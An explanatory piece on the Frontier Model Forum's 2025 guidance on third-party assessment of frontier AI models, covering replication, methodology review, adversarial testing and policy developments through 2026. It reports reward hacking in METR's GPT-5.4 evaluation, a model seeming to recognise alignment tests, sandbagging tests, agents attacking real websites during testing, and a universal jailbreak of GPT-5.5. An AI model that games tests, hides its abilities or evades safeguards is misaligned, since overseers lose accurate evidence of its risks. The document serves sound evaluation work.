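# Frontier Model Forum guidance on third-party assessment of frontier models

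## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and what has it published on outside assessment?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that large AI developers founded in 2023 to work out shared ways of managing the most severe risks from their most capable systems. It publishes guidance, supports research, and gives its members a channel for warning one another about threats. Its main publication on outside assessment is *Third-Party Assessments*, a technical report dated 4 August 2025. In a third-party assessment, people outside the developer examine an AI model, its safeguards or the developer's safety claims. These assessors are also called evaluators, auditors or testers.

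Third-party assessment matters because AI companies do much of the safety testing of their own models and then decide whether to release them based partly on those tests. An outside assessor gives everyone else a second opinion. The value of that opinion depends on who picks the assessor and what the assessor is allowed to examine, and the Forum's guidance gives developers considerable discretion over both.

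### Founders, members and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as a trade organisation and noted that, earlier that month, the White House had announced a voluntary agreement on AI safeguards with those four companies plus Meta, Amazon and the start-up Inflection. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024. The Forum announced that both, like the existing members, had to show that they were building towards or deploying frontier models and had a track record of building safety measures into development. These six firms were the only members on the Forum's *Membership* page in June 2025, and its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, from December 2025, lists one board member from each.

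According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page, executive director Chris Meserole leads the organisation, and a board of representatives from the member firms oversees it. The annual report lists six board members, four of whom hold policy or public-affairs posts at their companies (OpenAI's representative heads national security policy, and Anthropic's heads global affairs). The board includes no assessors, academics or government officials. Members' fees fund the Forum, whose operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, enough for a small secretariat. The Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. These mandates don't include testing models or certifying those who test them.

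The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations. It says it does not lobby, but it does answer requests for comment from US agencies, and its *Publications* page lists testimony for a House subcommittee hearing on AI security in June 2026. The Forum is probably better placed to know what its members do than almost anyone outside those firms. But the companies whose models are assessed also paid for and oversaw the Forum's account of how assessment works, which is a reason to read it with some caution.

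Membership of the Frontier Model Forum only loosely obliges a company to allow outside assessment. The Forum has three membership criteria. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must have a track record on safety, which means published guidelines for evaluating and mitigating risks, and review processes that may lead it to delay or suspend a release. It must also commit to taking part in the Forum's work and helping to fund it for at least three years. The safety criterion also requires evidence that the company supports AI safety research, "including both third-party evaluations and independent studies" of AI's effects on society. A company could meet that wording by funding an outside group's research. The criterion does not explicitly require a member to submit its own models to an assessor, or specify how often or before which decisions it should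 do so.

Some of the members' money reaches outside evaluators through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund whose aims include independent, standardised evaluations. The Forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors set it up in late 2023. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in a second round in November 2025. By then the Forum was managing the fund directly because the Meridian Institute, which had previously run it, was closing down. One grantee, the biosecurity group SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions with text and images to measure whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Such grants pay for tests that both assessors and developers can use, but don't give assessors access to unreleased models.

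### Models, thresholds and the two stages of assessment

The word "frontier" in the Forum's name refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which can write text and code, answer questions and carry out tasks across many fields. For membership, the Forum more exactly defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on a range of ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk abilities. A new model can therefore qualify without being the best in the world. The Forum chose this looser test to include more firms than the one or two in the lead at a given moment.

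Each of the six members has a frontier AI framework, a written policy that sets out which severe risks the company tests for, what level of ability concerns it, and what it does when a model reaches that level. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google's the Frontier Safety Framework. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have policies with similar names. The frameworks mainly cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI systems that can do AI research by themselves. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people or undermine their control over it.

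A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives the example of a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. A mitigation is any measure that lowers the risk from a model with such abilities. For example, the developer may filter the model's outputs, restrict who can use it, or train it to refuse certain requests.

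Frameworks typically put these pieces together in two stages, and the developer's own staff carry out both.

The first stage is the capability assessment, which asks whether the model has crossed a threshold. The Forum describes three common ways of finding out, in rising order of effort:

- A relative capability assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older one. If the new model is broadly weaker than a model that the developer already judged safe without safeguards, the developer can stop there. It can also stop if the new model is about as strong as one that particular safeguards made safe, provided that it will use similar safeguards again.
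- A bottleneck assessment starts from what experts think holds an attacker back. If they believe novices fail at biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, the developer tests whether the model can supply those skills.
- A threat simulation assessment acts out a large part of the attack in a safe form. Novices try to complete the steps, some with the model and some without, and the developer measures how much the model raises their success rate.

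If the model crosses a threshold, the second stage begins: the developer applies mitigations, then assesses whether they work and whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed with training or release. Some frameworks specify the safeguards a developer must have in place once a model reaches a given ability, while others require a new judgement of the overall risk after the mitigations are applied. Whether the risk is low enough also depends on how the developer plans to release the model, since a system for a few vetted customers carries different risks from one open to the public.

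Outsiders usually learn how a third-party assessment went, and often first learn that it happened, from the system card, which some companies call a model card. The developer publishes this document with the model as its own account of the tests and safeguards.

Assessors might check whether a biology test measures the skills that matter in the first stage, or try to break through the safeguards in the second. According to the Forum, this work complements the internal process but does not replace it. The Forum published its first text devoted to outside assessment just over two years after it was founded.

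### What the Forum wrote before August 2025

The Forum's first issue brief, *What is Red Teaming?*, is dated 24 October 2023, one day before the founders announced an executive director. Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. Either a developer's own staff or outsiders can do it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published on 31 July 2024, covers testing more generally and draws on interviews and workshops with safety experts from the member firms. Most of its advice is about test design. For example, the Forum advises evaluators to test the whole deployed system as well as the bare model, and to vary the wording of their prompts because small changes can move the scores a good deal. It also suggests that subject-matter experts advise evaluators on risks beyond their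 own knowledge, at every step from designing a test to improving it. Finally, it suggests that developers disclose some of a test's questions so that external experts can judge whether the test is valid, and keep the rest hidden so that they cannot leak into the training data of later models and spoil the results. The brief does not recommend that an outside party test a model before release.

The Forum then published two taxonomies on 20 December 2024. One classifies safety evaluations done before a frontier model is deployed, and the other does the same for biology alone, sorting evaluations by method and domain. Such classification is useful because a developer and an assessor who use the same word for different tests will have trouble comparing their results. The Forum's annual report places the general taxonomy among the briefs that led up to the 2025 technical reports.

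The brief of 18 March 2025, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, proposed three tiers for information from biological safety tests: some for the general public, some only for trusted networks of experts, and some that the developer should keep private. Some information would be held back because a detailed account of what a model can do with pathogens might help someone misuse it, or draw attention to the possibility. This is a real concern, and one that other fields share. But withholding information also means that the public will sometimes have to take the results of the most important tests on trust. Giving an assessor access to the second or third tier would be one remedy.

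The Forum's series of technical reports on putting frameworks into practice began on 22 April 2025 with the report on capability assessments, the source of the three methods above. The Forum listed third-party assessment among the subjects that report does not cover, along with the testing of safeguards and monitoring after release, and promised that future reports would address some of them. The report does include outside experts as consultants on threat modelling, which means setting out how an attack might unfold. For objectivity, it relies on the company keeping the team that builds a model separate from the team that assesses it. The Forum published two more reports in June 2025, on risk thresholds and on mitigations, and described these too as dealing mainly with internal methods.

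*Third-Party Assessments*, published on 4 August 2025 as the fourth report in the series, filled a gap the Forum itself had identified. It sorts outside work into three functions: confirming the developer's tests, probing its safety claims by independent methods, and adding expertise it lacks. The report describes how each function works and where it falls short, then lists what makes an assessment effective. It ends with what is still missing, such as common methods, secure ways of giving assessors access, and lasting funding for their work.

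### The standing of the August 2025 report

Where the report refers to developers' practices, it "primarily describes approaches used or considered by various FMF members". The Forum presents these as current and emerging practices rather than as a code of conduct or prescribed standards, and in its view such standards did not yet exist.

The words "or considered" mean that a practice can be in the report because all six members follow it, because one of them tried it once, or because someone thought about it but has not done it. The reader can't tell which, since the report ties no practice to a particular member, such as Microsoft or Meta. The report does name two assessors. METR tests how well models work autonomously, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. But the report does not identify which companies gave either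 assessor access, or on what terms.

The report's wording is cautious. Assessments "can" bring benefits "in appropriate contexts", and developers "may" engage assessors. "Must" and "should" appear occasionally and mostly apply to the assessors, who must stay independent of the development process, should provide sufficient security guarantees, and must show that they can handle privileged access before they get it. The nearest equivalent for developers is a statement that they "can support growth" of the field by engaging constructively with assessors and providing appropriate access. This caution is defensible, since the field was young and few organisations could do the work, as the Forum points out, and a premature rule might have fixed bad methods in place. But it also means that a member could decline every practice in the report without contradicting it.

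The Forum's report excludes broader AI auditing, general tests of model performance, and assessments of regulatory compliance. An audit required by statute is therefore outside its scope, even if the auditor runs the same biology tests as a voluntary assessor. The Forum also did not try to match its three functions to terms such as verification, validation and accreditation, which have settled meanings in older industries. It acknowledged the existing standards and scholarship, and said it planned to do the mapping in a follow-on publication.

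The report is therefore not binding. It creates no procedure for checking on members, and the Forum has attached no penalty to ignoring it. A company can match the guidance while making most of the choices itself.

### Since August 2025

More than a year later, the Forum had not published the follow-on. As of 10 September 2026, its publications list had one further technical report, on managing advanced cyber risks, and six issue briefs from 2026, on subjects including AI agent security, incident reporting and testing models in several languages. None appears from its title to be about outside assessment. The closest in subject is a September 2025 comment on a draft outline from NIST, the US standards agency, for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

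In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*, Ferreira (2026) reported in November that the Forum had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The system resembles the one security teams use to score software flaws, and grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A common scale might well help assessors report what they find, but it would not determine who assesses a model or when.

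Some of the Forum's members have meanwhile started working on rules for assessors elsewhere. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with other leading developers on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be separate from the Forum. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on people familiar with the matter, reported that the launch was planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027, without government oversight. Later in September, six companies, four of them Forum members, pledged in a White House accord to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported.

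Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the three firms first wanted federal oversight, but that effort stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The firms now want an authority modeled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors, which the Forum has never done. Stan's outlet had not independently confirmed the plan, and the reports gave no details of how the authority would enforce its standards.

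## What is a third-party assessment meant to do?

In its August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum describes three functions of third-party assessment: confirmation (checking the developer's own tests and reasoning), robustness assessment (testing the developer's safety claims by other methods) and supplementation (adding skills and staff the developer lacks).

These functions support very different conclusions. An assessor who re-runs a biology test and gets the same score has decent evidence that the score wasn't a fluke, but no evidence that the test has much to do with biological weapons. Someone who reads in a system card that a model went through "third-party assessment" can't tell from that phrase which of these questions the assessor looked into.

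### Confirmation

An assessor doing confirmation works within the developer's own framework, taking its tests and thresholds as given. The assessor checks whether the developer did the work properly and whether the results support its conclusion. The Forum divides confirmation into replication testing, methodology review and holistic review.

In replication testing, the assessor runs the developer's tests again. When the risk is high and the budget allows, this can mean repeating a whole suite with the same prompts and scoring. More often, according to the Forum, assessors repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, matter a lot for safety, or fall close to a threshold. For example, an assessor might repeat the tests a developer used to conclude that its model falls just short of being able to do AI research by itself.

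Replication is a good way to catch mistakes in how a test was run. An assessor who follows the written procedure may find that the developer's staff made an error. The assessor may also find that the score changes a lot when a prompt is slightly reworded, which the developer hadn't tried, that the scoring method favours some kinds of answer for no good reason, or that the result depends on a setting such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

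The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a full replication takes a lot of time and computing power. The assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model and a complete record of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rubrics, and these are hard to get. Some tests rely on trade secrets or on infrastructure that the developer can't safely share. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, two careful runs will rarely produce exactly the same score.

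A faithful re-run also tends to repeat any fault in the test itself. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists several such faults. A task may be impossible because a file is missing, the answers may have been in the model's training data, or the model may find a shortcut that earns credit without doing the intended work (reward hacking). OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which estimated the model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. The estimate from the raw results was about 13 hours. It fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers examined how the model had earned its successes and threw out those that came from reward hacking. A second run with the same automatic scoring would probably have given an estimate of about 13 hours again.

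Finding such faults requires examining the test as well as its output. In a methodology review, the assessor reads the test's design, the reasoning behind it, the scoring rubric and the statistics, usually without running anything. The assessor asks whether the test measures an ability that leads to harm, which tasks or kinds of user it leaves out, and whether the scoring and statistics support the conclusion.

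In the Forum's biology example, a developer might test a model's knowledge of pathogens and treat a high score as a sign that the model can help someone build a biological weapon. But the questions may only measure general microbiology, which many harmless students know. If a lack of laboratory skill is what holds novices back, the questions should cover laboratory protocols and be about as hard as the problems that stop real novices. A badly chosen test can overstate the danger of a model that has memorised a textbook, or understate the danger of one that is weak on facts but good at troubleshooting a failed experiment.

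The hacking example concerns capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Developers like them because a computer can check whether the player found the text. The reviewer has to judge whether the exercises require real attack skills or mainly reward puzzle-solving. A reviewer can also spot tests that cover facts but not planning over many steps, and tests that are too easy or too hard. An easy test won't distinguish today's models from dangerous ones, and a model that fails a hard test can still give an attacker real help.

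OpenAI sought a methodology review of this kind for its release of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Its staff had tried to retrain the model to be dangerous, to find out whether a malicious actor could. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked outsiders to review these experiments rather than repeat them because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, made 17 recommendations. It says that its review was intentionally narrow and that OpenAI supplied guidelines on which recommendations were in scope. OpenAI says that it changed the final retraining process in response to the assessors' feedback, and that it published its reasons whenever it rejected a suggestion.

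That is reasonable evidence that a methodology review can improve a test, but weaker evidence about gpt-oss itself, because the reviewers still depended on OpenAI's own runs. The Forum acknowledges that methodology reviews in general can't catch errors that only appear when someone carries out the test.

In a holistic review, the assessor examines how the developer gets from test results to a decision. The assessor reads the developer's argument that a model is safe enough to release. This argument is sometimes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the Forum's example, a developer claims that a model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". The assessor traces that claim back to the evidence, identifies the assumptions, and asks what would make the claim stop being true.

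The errors here are errors of reasoning, and the Frontier Model Forum lists several that reviewers look for:

- The developer treats a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. For example, it may conclude that its safeguards are secure because nobody broke them, when the testers only had a few days to try.
- It relies on results that favour release and dismisses the ones that don't.
- It argues in a circle, so that the conclusion rests on an assumption nobody has checked.
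- It assumes that attackers are less capable than they are, when a simple trick might get past the safeguards.

A reviewer can also check whether several layers of protection are independent. If the same trick defeats both the model's refusal training and the filter on its outputs, using both offers little more protection than using one.

Holistic review comes closest of the three kinds of confirmation to answering what the public cares about, whether the company had good grounds to release the model. But it depends heavily on what the company has written down. The Forum points out that documents describe how safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they work under stress. A review also reflects one moment, while the system keeps changing. Two reviewers may reach different judgements from the same documents. Reviewers who only read documents are also less likely to discover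 a new way around the safeguards than those who attack the safeguards directly.

### Robustness assessment

In a robustness assessment, the assessor chooses the method. The Forum distinguishes open-ended assessment, in which assessors run their own tests of a model's abilities and behaviour, from adversarial testing, in which they try to defeat the model's safeguards.

The Forum's examples of open-ended assessment are METR's tasks for measuring autonomy and Apollo Research's tests for scheming. An assessor might study how a model responds to ambiguous instructions, how it plans over a long period, or whether the same odd behaviour appears in seemingly unrelated tasks. Such work can reveal dangers the developer didn't think to test for. It can also strengthen the conclusion that a model lacks some ability, because separate groups that reach it using different methods are less likely to share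 a mistake than groups running the same test.

Open-ended assessment can also expose weak elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. OpenAI describes an evaluation in which the UK government's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills on simulated networks. When the institute raised the limit on how much text a model could process per attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small chunks of text), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. An assessor who stopped at 10 million tokens would have substantially underestimated the models' hacking ability. A low score therefore shows what a model did with a particular token limit and set of tools, and the model might do considerably better with more.

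The Forum lists three limits of open-ended assessment. Assessors' methods vary in quality. Few people are good at both drawing out a model's abilities and judging what they mean in a field like biology. And new tests take a lot of time and money to develop.

The Forum's report doesn't discuss the possibility that a model may know it is being tested. According to OpenAI, Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it understood that high scores might lead the developer to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two versions of one test and 99.6% on another task. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples, compared with none in the comparison condition. It's hard to know how much to rely on good behaviour in a test that the model may have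 recognised.

Alex Mallen, a researcher at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure a model's test results mean much outside the test setting. But he thinks there is now pretty strong evidence that when current systems cheat on a task, they aren't doing so to further some long-term goal beyond it.

Adversarial testing is narrower in scope. The assessor tries to get the model to do what its safeguards should prevent, perhaps through a jailbreak, a reworded request, or a long conversation that gradually weakens the model's refusals. A chemist might write the name of a dangerous compound in an unusual notation to see whether the filter still detects it. How intensively the testers probe the model depends on the planned release. They worry mainly about skilled, well-funded attackers if only a few customers will have access, but for a public release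 they also have to consider what an unskilled but persistent user could do.

The Frontier Model Forum reports from this work that safety training often changes a model only superficially and leaves its harmful abilities accessible. Safeguards that block a direct request may also fail against an indirect one. According to OpenAI, expert testers at the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single pattern of attack that worked across all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build software that reapplied the pattern at each turn of the conversation.

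In adversarial testing, a single attack that reliably gets past the safeguards refutes the claim that they hold, while a failed attempt shows only that these testers didn't find such an attack in the time they had. The Forum similarly says that the outcome depends on the testers' skill and creativity, and that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release, when many more people are trying.

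### A score close to the threshold

An invented example shows how these kinds of assessment differ. Suppose a developer has a set of 100 hacking tasks, and its framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 50 of them. The developer runs the set once, and its model solves 46. The developer announces that the model is below the threshold. An assessor then replicates the test, and the model solves 52.

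It would be natural to think that one of them had made a mistake. But chance alone could easily produce this gap. If each task is an independent trial, a score *p* on *n* tasks has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 5 percentage points for each run. If the two runs are also independent of each other, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.46 × 0.54/100 + 0.52 × 0.48/100) ≈ 0.071,

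or about 7 points. The actual difference is 6 points, less than one standard error, so the two results agree.

Neither result settles which side of the 50% threshold the model is on, because the developer's 46% and the assessor's 52% are both within one standard error of it. Pooling the runs gives 98 successes in 200 attempts, or 49%, which is still within one standard error (about 3.5 points) of the threshold. If the model's true success rate were 46%, it would take roughly 620 tasks before the threshold was two standard errors away. This is a problem for replication, since the Forum says that assessors tend to repeat results near a threshold, and a single re-run is least likely to resolve those.

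The two runs may also not be independent. If both used the same 100 tasks, the model probably passed most of the easy ones and failed most of the hard ones both times, so the scores should differ by less than the formula suggests. If the model had an even chance of passing 20 of the tasks and got the same result every time on the other 80, the standard error of the difference would be only about 3 points. A gap of 6 would then be a good reason to check whether the assessor had used a different prompt or setting. The assessor could find out how much the results vary by running each task several times.

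A methodology review could reveal problems with the test that no number of re-runs would. Suppose the reviewer reads the tasks and finds that ten are impossible because of a missing file. Without those ten, the developer's 46 successes are out of 90 tasks, or 51%, which puts the model above the 50% threshold. The reviewer then finds that another 20 tasks are word puzzles that require no attack skill, and that the model solved 18 of them. Without the puzzles, the score is 28 out of 70, or 40%. The reviewer should also ask why the developer chose 50% and whether that threshold is still right now that the set of tasks has changed.

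An assessor doing open-ended work might build a simulated company network instead of using the 100 tasks, and give the model better tools and more time. Suppose the model takes control of the network in three attempts out of ten. The assessor couldn't tell from this whether the model would score above 50% on the developer's tasks, but it would disprove a claim by the developer that the model couldn't break into such a network unaided. Ten failures would have been less informative, because the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

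By the end, the model's score has been 46%, 52%, 51% and 40%, though no one acted in bad faith. Someone still has to decide which score to use. The Forum's report contains no rule for cases where the assessor's result and the developer's fall on opposite sides of a threshold. A cautious developer could treat the model as having crossed the threshold whenever the evidence leaves real doubt.

### Supplementation

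In supplementation, an outside expert joins the developer's own testing. A biosecurity specialist might help the developer work out how an attack would unfold and then design a test around the hardest step. A professional penetration tester might judge whether a model's hacking skills would be useful against a real target. The Forum says developers most often want specialist knowledge from these experts, though some experts also bring methods from fields like software security or help with the workload when a company has a lot of testing to do.

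This can prevent serious errors. An AI researcher may not recognise that an innocent-looking answer about a virus supplies the piece of knowledge a novice was missing, whereas a virologist might see it at once. The Frontier Model Forum lists limits for the other kinds of assessment, but for supplementation it only describes the conditions for success, such as a clear scope of work and good communication with the developer's staff. The obvious limit is that the expert's job isn't to check the developer's conclusions. The Forum acknowledges this, saying that such work is "less about evaluating claims related to the safety of a model" than about designing tests or adding capacity.

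The Forum counts hiring outside experts as third-party assessment because expertise is scarce. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity, some of the relevant knowledge is classified, and a developer can't keep a large team on staff for every possible risk. These are good reasons to hire outside experts, but weaker reasons to use the same term for hiring a consultant and for having someone challenge the developer's results.

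These types of assessment can overlap. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful. They scored how much the model would help a novice and how much it would help an expert like themselves. OpenAI used these scores in its own assessment, so this looks like supplementation. But the experts chose the scenarios, and OpenAI says they stress-tested its claims about how much the model could help novices, which is close to robustness assessment. Methodology review can also shift from checking the developer's work to contributing to it. The Forum says it is most valuable early on, while the developer can still change the test, but a reviewer who has helped to improve a test is partly judging their own work by the time the results come in.

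The broad definition makes a count of "third-party assessments" nearly meaningless. A company that reports five might have had five independent groups challenge its claims, or hired five consultants to help write its tests. Companies also define the term differently, so the same year of work could produce quite different totals. OpenAI counts its expert panels as third-party assessment, but it lists structured red teaming and its work with the British and American government institutes among the other ways it uses outside expertise. The Forum would treat outside red teaming as adversarial testing, and therefore as third-party assessment.

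The Forum uses the term even more loosely when it says that open-ended assessment can also involve a company's own employees, if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. Such an internal team may do excellent work, but it isn't a third party in any ordinary sense. A developer's report would be more informative if it stated, for each assessment, what claim the assessor examined and who chose the method.

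GovAI's paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern their models internally. An assessor doing a holistic review could read the company's policy on internal use, but none of the three functions, as the Forum describes them, involves observing whether staff follow it.

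### Verification, validation and audit

In engineering, verification ordinarily means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job people need it for. A bridge that matches its drawings but is too narrow for the traffic would pass verification and fail validation.

The Forum's functions match these terms only roughly. Confirmation resembles verification, because the Forum describes part of it as checking whether a developer's tests match the developer's internal requirements. But a methodology reviewer who asks whether a biology test measures weapon-building ability is validating the test, though not the model. Open-ended assessment is also closer to validation, because the assessor checks whether a safety claim holds outside the tests the developer chose. Adversarial testing closely resembles penetration testing in computer security.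 Supplementation is neither verification nor validation, and most industries would call it consulting.

Part of the difficulty is that verification needs a specification. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) contrasts frontier models with a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation). The X-ray program takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, so it is fairly easy to write down what it should do and how it might go wrong. Nobody can specify this in advance for a model that will answer almost any question.

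The strictest kind of verification uses formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system has a certain property. A draft ISO/IEC specification for AI systems includes these methods, but in its comment the Forum agrees with NIST's draft that they often aren't feasible for large AI models. When assessors say they have verified a safety claim about a frontier model, they normally mean that they looked at the evidence and found it good enough.

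Established standards also separate testing a product from certifying it. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue entry for a European report on conformity assessment, lists testing, inspection, verification, validation, certification and accreditation as distinct activities. Certification ends with a formal statement that something meets a set of requirements, and accreditation establishes that the people making such statements are competent. No assessment in the Forum's scheme ends with a certificate. The Forum also told NIST that testing during development and testing for conformity assessment have different goals, even where the methods overlap, and asked NIST to clarify whether the planned standard would cover both.

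An audit would go further than the functions the Forum describes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access. Verifying claims overlaps with the Forum's confirmation and robustness assessment, but evaluation against standards has no counterpart in its scheme. The difference would matter most when a developer follows a lax policy of its own. An assessor doing confirmation could correctly report that the company had met its internal requirements, while an auditor with an outside standard could say that those requirements were too weak. The auditor would need a good outside standard, however, and the Forum's view was that none existed yet.

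As of September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had not published its promised mapping of the functions onto these terms. Its comment to NIST mentions confirmation, independent methods and added capacity as practices a standard could draw on, but doesn't specify which count as verification or validation.

The vocabulary for AI is still changing, but that only partly excuses the Forum. In a 2025 outline, NIST planned to begin a standard by defining the main terms and explaining how evaluation differs from testing, but in August 2026 the standard was still a draft outline. In a separate draft on building custom evaluations of AI systems, NIST asked the public how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification, with comments open until 6 October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The Forum itself describes the existing standards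 and scholarship as substantial, and it could have published a provisional mapping without waiting for NIST to finish.

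## When should a model be assessed from outside?

The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment most valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold, when the developer is using a new kind of mitigation, or when the testing requires specialised or classified knowledge that the developer lacks. The developer decides whether any of these conditions applies, and may decline an assessment even if one does. Some laws and bills leave developers less choice, often by requiring any company above a certain size to have an outside check every year.

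### The conditions the Forum names

A measurement error matters most when a model is near a capability threshold, because a small error there can change whether the developer has to add safeguards. If a model solves 5 of 100 hacking tasks and the threshold is 50, the test could be fairly inaccurate without changing the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum therefore says that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from the critical thresholds, while a model approaching or exceeding them might benefit from a robustness assessment as well. It doesn't specify how close a model has to be, so two developers whose models get the same score could choose different depths of assessment.

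A new mitigation has no record of withstanding attacks. Its developers have probably tested it against the attacks they thought of while building it, so an outsider who thinks of others is especially useful. But the Forum doesn't define what counts as new, so a developer that retrains an existing output filter on new data could reasonably call the result either a new mitigation or an update.

In specialised and classified fields, the developer may be unable to do the testing properly. If judging a model's answer about nuclear weapons requires classified information, a company without that information can't tell whether the answer is dangerous, but a government laboratory with cleared staff can. The Forum says only that outside help "may be particularly helpful" in these fields, though it is close to a necessity.

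The Forum also expects developers to consider how they will deploy the model, which risks concern them, what their own staff know, and how qualified the available assessors are. So a developer with a strong reason to want an assessment may still not arrange one if it doubts that the available assessors could do it well.

### Before or after release

The best time for an assessment depends on its type. Methodology review should happen early, while holistic review often comes last, after the results are available. The Forum adds that holistic review works best when the reviewer and the developer have time to discuss problems and revise. Adversarial testers need the proposed safeguards in place, and can test them either before release or on the live system.

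The Frontier Model Forum says open-ended tests are most valuable on a representative model that the developer is preparing to deploy or has already deployed. An assessor who tests an early version may measure quirks that later training removes, or miss abilities that it adds. This is a sound reason to wait, but if the final version is ready only days before launch, a test that takes weeks will end after the release. The Forum doesn't suggest a minimum time for testing before release.

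An assessment after release can still do some good. If an assessor breaks the safeguards of a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can repair them or withdraw the model. The developer can't withdraw a model like gpt-oss once people have downloaded copies. The Forum doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of release in its advice on timing, although the case for testing beforehand is much stronger when a release can't be undone.

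A model can also cause harm before its release. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), AI agents carried out a series of attacks on business and government websites in 2026 while their hacking ability was being tested. An assessor brought in only shortly before release would have been too late to prevent these attacks.

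### Why the developer decides

Under the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, developers arrange outside assessments "where appropriate" and choose "the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The Forum says it leaves this open because qualified assessors are scarce, there are no technical standards to make their results comparable, and testing is slow and expensive. It also regards outside assessment as only one of several ways to build confidence in a safety claim.

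These are reasons not to require a full assessment of every model, but they are much weaker reasons to let each company decide alone which models to leave out. If assessors are scarce, somebody has to rank the models by risk, but a regulator or the assessors themselves could do that. Without standards, it is hard to compare two companies' results, but an assessor can still find a working jailbreak. The cost is probably modest for companies that spend billions of dollars on AI, so the assessors' limited time is likely to be the tighter constraint.

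A more basic objection to relying on the developer's judgement is that a developer that underestimates its model will also fail to see that the model needs an outside check. In the earlier example of 100 hacking tasks with a threshold of 50, suppose the developer calls in an assessor whenever a model solves at least 40. The model solves only 33 because the developer gives it too little computing effort per attempt. If more effort raised the score by 59%, the largest gain in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, the model would solve about 52 and pass the threshold. But because the developer sees only the score of 33, it neither strengthens its safeguards nor calls in the assessor who might have discovered the mistake.

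A developer that makes the opposite error, measuring 52 when the right figure is 33, will call in an assessor, who may find the mistake and spare the company some unnecessary safeguards. A policy like this therefore tends to bring in outsiders to correct harmless overestimates but not dangerous underestimates.

The Forum acknowledges that a developer's methods can systematically underestimate risk, and says a methodology reviewer can identify where they do, but only if the developer has asked for a review. The problem is just as serious in specialised fields, because a company that knows little about virology may not realise how much it is missing. It is less serious for new mitigations, because a company usually knows when it has built something new.

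A developer could reduce the problem without any law. It could call in an assessor when a model's score is still far below the threshold, or have outsiders assess a random sample of the models it considers safe, but the Forum doesn't propose either measure.

### The European Union's default

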